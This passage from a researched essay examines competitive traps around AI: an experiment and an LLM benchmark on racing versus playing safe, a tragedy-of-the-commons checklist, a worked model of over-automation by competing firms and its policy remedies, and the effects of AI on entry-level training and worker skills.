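When the maximum risk is 10 percent, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if they both race than if they both play safe, so there is no dilemma. A maximum between about 13 and 51 percent would have created a prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers did not test one in that range. At 60 and 90 percent, the players are in an assurance game, where playing safe is the better choice only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. That likelihood must be at least about 68 percent in the 60 percent group, but only 3 percent in the 90 percent group.

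People barely responded to this difference. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90 percent group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, but it did not. They also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played, and found no sign that it did. The players' choices are harder to judge because they could switch between rounds. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards beats an always-Safe rival by half a step while taking little risk. But even when the researchers allowed for players who copy their rival's last move, starting Safe and then copying was the only equilibrium at 90 percent.

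The rival's previous move did predict an Unsafe choice. In one statistical model, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. This fits the idea that racing spreads as players respond to one another, although the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simpler statistical model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to play Unsafe, but this effect only narrowly reached statistical significance. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

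The 10 percent group played Unsafe more often, but the researchers recruited it later, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The players could not talk or make agreements. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm rivals and the public.

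### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports running the same race, with the same three risk levels, on AI language models. It compares 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

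The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100 percent at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding rivals therefore had no consistent effect, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

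The wording of the instructions could matter more than the game. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. The models also may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs.

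Another test suggests that models differ in whether they follow the incentives. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 1,535 written scenarios about AI risks, each built around a simple game. Gemini 3 Flash made the choice that was best for both players together in 18 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 85 percent of the assurance games. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98 and 70 percent, so it cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemmas, where a self-interested player would not cooperate. Neither study is good evidence of how AI companies will behave, but a company that lets a model make competitive decisions could race more or less depending on which model it picks and how it words the instructions.

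### Five conditions for a tragedy

Dasdan offers a checklist for recognizing situations in which rivals harm themselves and cannot easily stop. He applies it to working hours, AI and older examples such as overgrazing:

1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage is better for each actor whatever the others do.
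4. Every actor would be better off if all held back than if none did.
5. Something makes agreements hard to enforce, such as the lack of a common authority or of reliable monitoring.

The third and fourth conditions matter most, because together they describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. The fifth condition concerns whether the actors can escape the dilemma. Dasdan treats their failure to do so as a hypothesis, correcting earlier versions of the paper that presented it as a proven result.

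He also gives an example in which only one of two players has a dominant strategy to race. The other would rather hold back, provided its rival does the same:

| | The eager player holds back | The eager player races |
|---|---|---|
| **The willing player holds back** | 3 each | willing 0, eager 4 |
| **The willing player races** | willing 2, eager 0 | 1 each |

The eager player races whatever its rival does, so the willing player races too, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. One determined racer can therefore lead a rival to race even if that rival wants to slow down. A rule to prevent this would need to bind only the eager player. If the rule deducted 2 points for racing, the eager player would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, and the willing player would then choose to hold back too.

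The checklist is less convincing as a measure of how hard a problem is. Dasdan uses his own judgement to grade each condition from low to extreme, then combines the grades into a "Tragedy Index". AI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs score 1,000 each. For the index, he replaces the third condition with the strength of the incentive to race when others do, which can be just as strong in an assurance game. Bank runs can therefore score the same as nuclear rivalry, even though insurance may be enough to stop a bank run but not nuclear rivalry. A larger benefit from mutual restraint also raises the score, although it makes an agreement easier to sustain.

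Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly meets all five conditions but concedes that it may be an assurance problem. He cites a model by Abraham and colleagues (2025) in which a race between states is a prisoner's dilemma under some assumptions and an assurance game under others.

### Rivals who do not know the game

Real companies and governments have no payoff table, so they may not know which game they are in. To build their test scenarios, Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 1,612 catalogued AI risks to six simple games. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic choices by several actors, and matched each of these to three games on average. The researchers had told it to include every plausible match, which raised the average. They then wrote scenarios that stated what each side stood to gain. Two people read thirty of these and agreed on the game in 26,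 which suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from not knowing the payoffs.

The payoffs also depend on what each side believes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on how bad they think losing control would be, how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain they are about who can build it. Depending on these factors, both pause, both race, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. In another case, the leader pauses while the state that is behind races to overtake it, so more trust between them would not help. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the costs they perceive, so evidence about the danger could change which game they are in.

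Rivals may also be wrong about each other's payoffs. Suppose a company has the assurance payoffs but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. The company needs to be at least 50 percent sure overall that the rival will hold back, so it must be at least 83 percent sure that a rival with assurance payoffs would do so. If it thinks the chance that the rival will race regardless is above 50 percent, it will race no matter what the rival says. Two companies that both want to hold back can therefore end up racing. Neither would discover its mistake by watching the other, because a company that races out of fear behaves the same way as one that races out of greed.

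A company can lose out by misjudging which game it is in. If it relies on a rival's promise to hold back in a prisoner's dilemma, it gets 1 while the rival gets 4. If it assumes the rival will race in an assurance game, it gets 2 when it might have had 4. The penalty of 1.5 points for racing would make holding back the best choice in all three games, whatever the rival did. Rivals could therefore agree to such a penalty without settling which game they are in, provided that somebody could detect racing and impose the penalty.

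## Competing firms that replace workers: a worked model

The earlier tables used made-up payoffs to show how rivals can get stuck. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) derive such payoffs from wages, the cost of AI and consumer spending. In their model, laid-off workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings but shares the lost sales with its competitors. Every firm can therefore see that layoffs are shrinking the market and still lay off more workers than is good for any of them.

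### From wages to a dominant strategy

Suppose seven identical firms sell the same product. Each has a fixed number of positions, and in each position one worker does one task for a wage *w* of 1. AI can do the task at a cost *c* of 0.30, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c* = 0.70.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and firms start with the easiest. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs *k*α, where the friction *k* sets how quickly the cost rises. With *k* = 1, the first task costs almost nothing to integrate and the one at the halfway point costs 0.50.

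Each layoff also reduces sales. Workers spend a share λ of their income, here 50 percent, on what these seven firms sell. Laid-off workers replace a share η of their lost wages, here 30 percent, through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. In the basic version of the model, the firms' owners spend nothing in the sector.

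The firms all produce the same amount and sell it at the same price, so each gets a seventh of the sector's revenue. A firm that automates a task therefore loses only 0.05 in sales, while its six rivals together lose the other 0.30, which is the externality.

A firm keeps automating as long as the saving exceeds its own lost sales plus the cost of integration. With *N* firms, it stops when *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0, which gives α = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. If the firms chose one rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count all 0.35 of the lost sales and stop at 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Acting separately, they automate 65 percent of tasks, although 35 percent would earn them the most. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, or 30 percentage points.

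A firm's profit per position, compared with what it would earn if no firm automated, is *s*α − *k*α²/2, minus ℓ times the average automation rate of all seven firms. This is 0.455 − 0.211 − 0.228, or about 0.016, if they all automate 65 percent, and about 0.061 if they all automate 35 percent. The table also shows what happens when one firm's automation rate differs from the rest.

| Profit per position | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
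|---|---|---|
| **One firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| **One firm automates 65%** | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Automating 65 percent earns a firm 0.045 more in either column, so automating at that level is a dominant strategy and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm alone stays at 35 percent, its payoff falls to −0.029, while each rival's rises from 0.016 to 0.031 because the firm preserves their customers as well as its own.

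The competitive penalty of 0.045 equals 4.5 percent of the wage. A firm that took the smaller step of going from 65 to 60 percent alone would lose only about 0.001 per position, while its rivals together would gain 0.015. If all seven took that step, each would earn 0.030 instead of 0.016. So the model shows why firms will not reach the joint optimum on their own, but it does not show that modest restraint would ruin them.

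Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas emphasize that over-automation hurts both owners and workers, but workers lose more. Including the wages that displaced workers replace, workers receive 0.755 per position when firms automate 35 percent of tasks and 0.545 when they automate 65 percent. This loss of 0.21 is nearly five times the owners' loss. Even if owners cooperated, they would still automate 35 percent of tasks, and workers would lose about a quarter of their income.

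### More rivals and better AI

Adding competitors makes the result worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales it destroys.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 |

As the number of firms grows without limit, automation approaches 70 percent, twice the joint optimum, and the owners' gain from AI disappears. This result is a weak argument for letting firms merge, because the model leaves out a monopolist's power to raise prices by producing less.

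"Better AI" can mean cheaper AI or AI that produces more, and the two have different effects. If the cost of AI fell from 0.30 to 0.10, firms would automate 85 percent of tasks and the joint optimum would rise to 55 percent. The gap between them would still be 30 points, because each firm already counts the whole cost saving.

If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm has another reason to automate, because it can take sales from its rivals. Suppose AI produces 10 percent more, and customers outside the sector spend 10 in total at seven firms with one position each. The firms would then automate about 78 percent of tasks. Since they all expand equally, none gains market share, and each ends up 0.032 worse off than if nobody had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. The share that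 would be best for the firms together stays at 35 percent, because the extra output only lowers the price. But buyers get more for their money, so the result does not mean that more productive AI makes society poorer.

The trap is harshest when AI is easy to install but not much cheaper than people. Suppose there is no friction and AI costs 0.80 per task. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.20 and costs the sector 0.35 in sales, but the firm itself loses only 0.05 of that. All seven firms would replace everyone, and each would end up 0.15 per position worse off than if none had. If AI cost 0.30, still with no friction, the firms would also replace everyone, but doing so would maximize their joint profit.

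### A tax on each automated task

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others. Each firm here ignores the 0.30 in sales that its rivals lose for each task it automates, so the corrective tax is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.30 per automated task. A firm then stops automating at 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.35, the joint optimum. Even half that tax, 0.15, would bring automation down to 50 percent and recover three-quarters of the profit that firms lose by racing, provided they got the revenue back.

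Whether owners would want the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue, which is 0.105 per position. Firms earn 0.016 by racing. If the government kept all the revenue out of the sector, they would earn −0.044 and would prefer to keep racing. If it paid every firm an equal share, however much each automated, they would earn the full 0.061. If it gave everything to workers, who spend half their income in the sector, firms would earn about 0.009, slightly less than by racing. Owners would need only about a seventh of the revenue to do as well as they do by racing, with workers receiving the rest.

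Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the tax revenue on retraining or on support for displaced workers. If those workers recovered more of their income, each layoff would reduce demand by less and the tax could fall over time. To collect the tax, the authorities would have to measure automation in each firm, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records.

### Why the other remedies fall short

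The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same seven firms. The gap is the difference between the share of tasks that firms automate and the share that would maximize their joint profit.

| Policy | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income from general revenue | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive 20% of profits | 64.5% | 35% | 29.5 |
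| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Retraining raises income replacement to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
| Severance of 0.32 per automated task | 35% | 19% | 16 |
| Four of the seven firms cooperate | 56% on average | 35% | 21 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. It raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates one more task, so it gives the firm no reason to stop automating sooner. Higher profits could also attract new firms, and automation would increase because each firm would bear a smaller share of the lost sales. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, the basic-income advocate Santens (2026) supports the automation tax but disagrees with the paper about basic income. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through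 lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a basic income would protect living standards, and they limit their conclusion to unconditional payments funded from general revenue. A government whose main aim is to prevent poverty might reasonably want a basic income even if it prevented no layoffs.

A profit tax fails because it reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion. Under a 25 percent tax, the extra profit from racing would fall from 0.045 to 0.034, but the firm would still earn more by racing.

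Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost spending to the sector. The effect is small because workers spend only half of that money in the sector, and most of the benefit goes to other firms. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, since each dollar a firm shared would bring it only about seven cents in sales.

Retraining addresses the source of the problem, which is the demand lost when workers are laid off. If laid-off workers recovered 65 percent of their former wages instead of 30, each automated task would destroy half as much demand and the gap would halve. The gap would shrink mainly because more automation would become worthwhile. Firms would automate slightly more than before, so retraining would not help a government keep people in their existing jobs.

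Workers might also bargain for severance pay. If they obtained 0.32 for each automated task, firms would automate about 35 percent of tasks, almost the same as under the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still consider this a partial remedy, because the payments also lower the automation rate that would maximize joint profit. They add that a firm's own workers have no reason to bargain over sales lost by its rivals. But severance does well in the example when judged by how many jobs survive. This gives some support to the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, which argues that the best AI policy for protecting workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

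### What four firms can do together

A coalition of four firms would count four-sevenths of the lost sales, instead of the one-seventh that a firm counts when acting alone. Each member would automate 0.70 − 4 × 0.05, or 50 percent of its tasks, halfway between 65 and 35 percent. The three outsiders would stay at 65 percent, so the sector's average would fall only to 56 percent.

Outsiders also earn more than members, at 0.046 per position against 0.028. A member that left would earn 0.031 even after the remaining three adjusted their own rates. By the same calculation, no coalition of more than three would hold together if the firms made the decision only once.

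Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among firms is self-enforcing. This follows from their assumption that firms choose only once, but most firms compete repeatedly. In the example, a firm that breaks an agreement among all seven gains 0.045 in that round but, if the others retaliate, loses 0.045 in every later round. Cooperation could last if the firms valued the next round at least half as much as the present one, the same threshold as in the earlier repeated game with two firms.

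The paper gives two reasons to doubt this: rivals cannot see how much a firm has automated, and much of the investment in AI is irreversible, so retaliation cannot undo a firm's lead. Both are claims about how industries work that don't follow from the theorem. Rivals can observe at least some automation, because companies announce layoffs and sometimes attribute them to AI. If a tax office could measure the rest from company records, a law could also require firms to publish the figures, which would make an agreement easier to police.

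### When AI does most of the work

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat an economy where AI has replaced most human labour as a separate case. They expect the cost savings there to be so large that replacing every worker maximizes firms' joint profit. Firms would then no longer be automating more than is jointly profitable, so an automation tax would have nothing to correct. Sales would settle at a floor that depended on customers outside the sector and on how much of their lost income displaced workers had replaced. The remaining problem would be the loss of wages for people who had lived on them.

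The paper's ranking of policies reverses after the transition. A profit tax does not change how much firms automate, so it is useless during the transition but a good way to raise money afterwards. The government could use it to fund a basic income, and firms would recover part of the cost when people spent the money. The government would have to compel firms to pay, since no firm gains by paying on its own.

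Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that even a planner who cared about workers would automate everything in this case, because the saving can grow without limit while the lost demand cannot. Their basic model does not support this. The saving from automating a task cannot exceed the wage, so even free AI would save only 1 per task in the example. The worker would lose 0.70 and the sector would lose 0.35 in sales, together more than the saving. A planner who gave equal weight to workers' and owners' income would therefore still leave the task to a person. The conclusion holds only if AI brings some benefit beyond saved wages, such as more goods.

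Owners might also respond to a shared danger by repressing workers rather than sharing income with them. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models an economy in which inequality makes a workers' revolt more likely. Each firm ignores its own contribution to that risk, so a state acting for the owners wants less automation than firms choose separately. But the state can also redistribute income or repress political action. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, and repression then allows more automation. Workers may therefore be worse off when owners recognize the danger and act together.

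### Where the lost spending might go

The gap depends heavily on how the sector is defined. Workers in the example spend half their income with the seven firms, far more than most people spend on banking or software. If they spent only 5 percent with those firms, the firms would automate 69.5 percent of tasks and the joint optimum would be 66.5 percent. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 3, so an agreement among banks alone would do little to preserve banks' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so looking at a single sector understates the harm. The problem is therefore larger, but solving it would require thousands of firms in different industries to act together.

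Some of the revenue that firms lose also goes to customers through lower prices. Total output in the basic model is the same however much firms automate, so when workers spend less, prices fall until everything sells. Customers whose incomes have not changed can then buy more. The model measures profits and workers' income in money and leaves out this gain.

Owners may also spend some of their extra profits in the sector. If they spent 20 percent of those profits there, firms would automate about 64 percent of tasks instead of 65. The paper argues that rich owners are more likely to save the money or buy luxuries, and that companies built to serve ordinary customers cannot quickly switch to selling them.

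But when owners save more, interest rates tend to fall and other people borrow and invest more, so saving does not necessarily remove money from the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in an economy without frictions, this would replace the lost demand and eliminate the case for their tax. They think demand is still lost when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, or when laid-off workers cannot borrow against future earnings. Their model has no interest rate, so the theorem does not cover this part of the argument.

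*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes interest rates. In its numerical example, automation raises the share of income going to capital from 40 to 43 percent and the economy's potential output by 10 percent. If the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, workers spend less, firms expect weak sales, and output eventually falls by about 7 percent. If the central bank keeps everyone employed instead, output rises, and workers' consumption falls at first but later exceeds its original level.

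The central bank may not be able to keep everyone employed on its own, because doing so can cause inflation in the early years and may later require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. They say they are not predicting a slump. In both papers, each firm ignores the demand it destroys, but in Fornaro and Wolf's model, whether automation ends in a slump or a boom depends on economic policy.

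In the seven-firm example, an employment subsidy of 0.30 for each task that a person still does could also close the gap, because it would have the same effect on a firm's choice as a tax of 0.30 on each automated task. American tax law currently favours automation. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax on labour at 25.5 percent, against 5 percent for software and equipment. This difference would encourage even a monopolist to automate too much, so excessive automation alone would not show that competition was to blame.

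### New jobs, lower wages and shorter weeks

If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would be above 1, automation would create demand, and the externality would be a benefit. With η at 1.2, firms in the example would automate about 71 percent of tasks, although 80 percent would maximize their joint profit, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this will happen soon, because past studies found that displaced workers had large and lasting earnings losses. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, observes that technology has historically created more demand for workers than it eliminated. Both can be true, because the studies follow people who lost their jobs, whereas consumer spending depends on what all workers earn. Spending could recover through other people's wages even if the displaced workers' earnings never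 did.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point about total income in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* He calculates that if AI raised economic growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, the economy would be about 34 percent larger after ten years than without AI. Workers' share of income could then fall from 60 to about 45 percent without reducing their total income. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that Anthropic's economists reach almost the same figures in their extreme scenario for 2030. The seven-firm example cannot produce this result because its output never grows. But Tabarrok's calculation assumes the faster growth, which weak demand prevents in Fornaro and Wolf's slump. Even if workers' total income did not fall, the people whose jobs disappear could still have large losses.

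Wages might also fall until people could compete with AI. If the wage in the example dropped from 1 to 0.60, firms would automate only 27 percent of tasks, but the joint optimum at that wage would be 9 percent. The gap would close completely only if wages fell to about 0.32, barely above the cost of AI. No firm would then gain by automating, so workers would keep their jobs but lose most of their pay.

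Less work need not mean layoffs. Tabarrok told Fortune that it could mean shorter weeks or longer retirements (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). The headline equates 40 percent unemployment with a three-day week. Sharing the remaining work would spare some people from losing all their work, but it would preserve demand only if hourly pay rose. If hourly pay stayed the same, workers as a group would earn no more than if 40 percent were unemployed, and firms would lose roughly the same sales.

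### Layoffs and demand so far

The theorem shows what firms will do if automation destroys demand and each firm bears only part of the loss, but it cannot measure how much demand AI is destroying now. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the trap would require layoffs on a larger scale than any so far, and they describe their contribution as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

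The paper cites evidence that firms are replacing people. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and companies named AI as a main reason in over half the cases. But a company may have its own reasons for blaming AI, and these counts do not show whether the workers found new jobs or spent less.

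Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes the timing of job losses in customer service and software development as surprising, because AI could do very little in 2022. Higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may explain some of the losses. Baker (2026) wrote in September, in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, that there was almost no evidence of an effect on employment so far. He added that careful studies predict AI will raise productivity by less than the 1995–2005 technology boom did.

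Tyler Cowen, another economist, expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, but expects the adjustment to be costly, according to Fortune (2026). That adjustment could still produce the trap for some years if displaced workers were slow to recover their incomes. According to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, one of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists is how quickly new jobs will appear. The pessimists also worry that AI will take over some jobs entirely and that competition from firms built around AI will speed up layoffs. The weak effects so far are limited evidence against these worries, because earlier AI systems could do much less of a job on their own.

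Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Falling profits would not be enough, because ordinary price competition can also lower profits by passing savings on to customers. A better test would compare businesses whose customers work in heavily automated industries with similar businesses whose customers do not. A loss of sales in the first group after the layoffs would be direct evidence of the demand loss in the model, although some of the spending might have moved elsewhere.

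## Entry-level training, hiring and academic publishing

The seven-firm model was about the customers that firms lose when they lay people off. A firm that stops hiring juniors may also leave its rivals short of experienced staff later. Whether this is a collective trap depends on who bears the loss. One test is whether a firm with no rivals would also stop hiring juniors. If it would, an agreement among rivals will not solve the problem.

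### Who pays to train the next experts

The economist Gary Becker argued that a competitive firm cannot recover the cost of teaching skills that are useful to every employer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) explains that a trained worker can leave for a firm that pays what they are now worth, so the firm that trained them has to match that wage to keep them. Workers therefore have to pay for such training themselves, by accepting low wages while they learn. In *The AI Becker problem*, published on Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano asks why Goldman Sachs would spend millions training analysts whom JPMorgan could then hire.

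Firms cover the cost of training juniors by giving them work that earns money while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the associate still needs training but brings in less money to pay for it.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain between a master and an apprentice. The apprentice has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the master stretches out the training and keeps the value of the apprentice's work. AI reduces what the master earns this way by taking over simple tasks, but it may also make fully trained experts more productive. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" (Kellogg Insight, 2026). In a later version of the paper, the outcome depends on the ratio of a graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform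 AI. If that ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the apprentice earns nothing for *T* years and then keeps everything they produce, but can leave early and live on what they have learned so far. At an interest rate *r*, an apprentice with *t* years left will stay only if they produce no more than e^(−*rt*) of a graduate's output, so the master teaches as fast as that limit allows. Discounted to the first day, each year of the apprentice's work is worth e^(−*rT*) of a graduate's yearly output, and the whole training is worth *T*e^(−*rT*). This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, which is ten years at 10 percent interest. The apprentice then starts at 1/*e*, or 37 percent, of a graduate's output.

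If AI can produce more than that 37 percent, a beginner at that level is no use to the master. The master has to teach the beginner enough to beat AI straight away, which leaves less training to offer in return for later work. If AI produces half as much as a graduate, training shrinks to 6.9 years and its value to the master falls from 3.7 years of a graduate's output to 3.5. If AI produces 80 percent as much, training lasts 2.2 years and is worth 1.8 years of output. Teaching also takes up the master's time, so at some point it stops being worthwhile. Garicano and Rayo warn that below the threshold, further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

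*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that the model follows only one master and one apprentice, so it does not show that rival firms are in a trap. If trained workers always earn exactly what they are worth, a firm gains nothing by poaching them. The harm falls on young people who would pay for training but cannot afford it, and a loan could solve that without any agreement among firms.

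The trap appears when experts are paid less than they are worth to employers, because firms can then profit from people their rivals trained. Suppose ten firms hire from the same pool, and each trained expert is equally likely to end up at any of them. Training a junior costs a firm $50,000 more than the junior brings in, and the resulting expert brings their employer $80,000 in profit. A firm that trains someone can expect only $8,000 of that profit, so no firm trains anyone. If every firm trained one junior, each could expect to be $30,000 better off. A levy on all ten firms, paid out to those that train, could fix this, as could a sector-wide labour contract requiring every firm to take on trainees.

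### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. The gap has grown since August 2025, mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people. Most of the decline is in jobs where AI does people's tasks instead of helping with them.

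*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes similar findings from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the labour market. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but barely changed in the wider economy. The groups also estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued, but they caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this gap.

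Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer jobs, and when they accounted for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They describe their results as early signs and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

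*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used one of those national surveys and found no spike in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree, even when the count included people outside the workforce who said they wanted a job. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop is employed but is not on the way to becoming a senior programmer.

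None of these figures shows that firms are relying on their rivals to train people. A firm might hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to be doing senior work too by the time they are ready for it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), by contrast, argues that AI's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and may fade as those experts retire.

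Firms might also find new ways to train people. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that call-centre staff could learn by supervising and correcting AI, moving up through jobs such as quality evaluator and AI conversation designer. It leaves open whether firms will pay for this or count on finding experienced people elsewhere. The evidence of a trap would be stronger if firms cut junior hiring while bidding up the pay of experienced staff they had not trained. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms are adjusting employment, not base pay.

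### Losing skills without any rivals

A firm can also damage its own workers' skills. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to do with AI. Using AI raises output immediately, but the worker practices less and gradually loses skill.

Suppose a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit a year without AI. If AI does a share *u* of the work, it adds *u* − *u*² to output, because the easiest tasks go to AI first. The worker's skill then moves toward 1 − *u*, closing 30 percent of the remaining gap each year. The table compares a patient decision-maker, who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, with a manager who discounts it at 50 percent. The last row shows the value of all future output in both cases, discounted at 10 percent a year.

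| | No AI | Patient decision-maker | Short-term manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Value of all output | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.80 |

The patient decision-maker gets higher output for about seven years and slightly lower output after that. They knowingly accept the later loss because the early gains are worth more to them. The short-term manager gets more at first and loses more later. A worker who plans a long career and cares about the future as much as the patient decision-maker does would be better off never using AI than following the manager's choice. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. They cite evidence that such losses happen, including a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues (2026), which found that the doctors' judgement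 gradually dulled as they used AI.

This trap can occur without competition, since a manager at a monopoly would make the same choice. A patient decision-maker accepts the later loss in return for the earlier gain. In the other case, the manager benefits while the worker bears the loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to whole organizations, which may suffer from the loss of skill long after the manager has collected the savings.

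A firm can therefore act alone, by judging managers on results over a longer period, setting aside some work for people to do without AI, or using AI for tasks where the worker's judgement still matters. Competition could make this harder if the firm had to survive several years of producing less than its rivals. Other employers may also get some of the benefit. *Managing the Human Fallback* considers workers whose skills the firm will need if its AI fails, but who can take those skills to another employer. The firm has a reason to preserve the skills it expects to keep, but Becker's problem applies to the rest.

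### More applications for the same jobs

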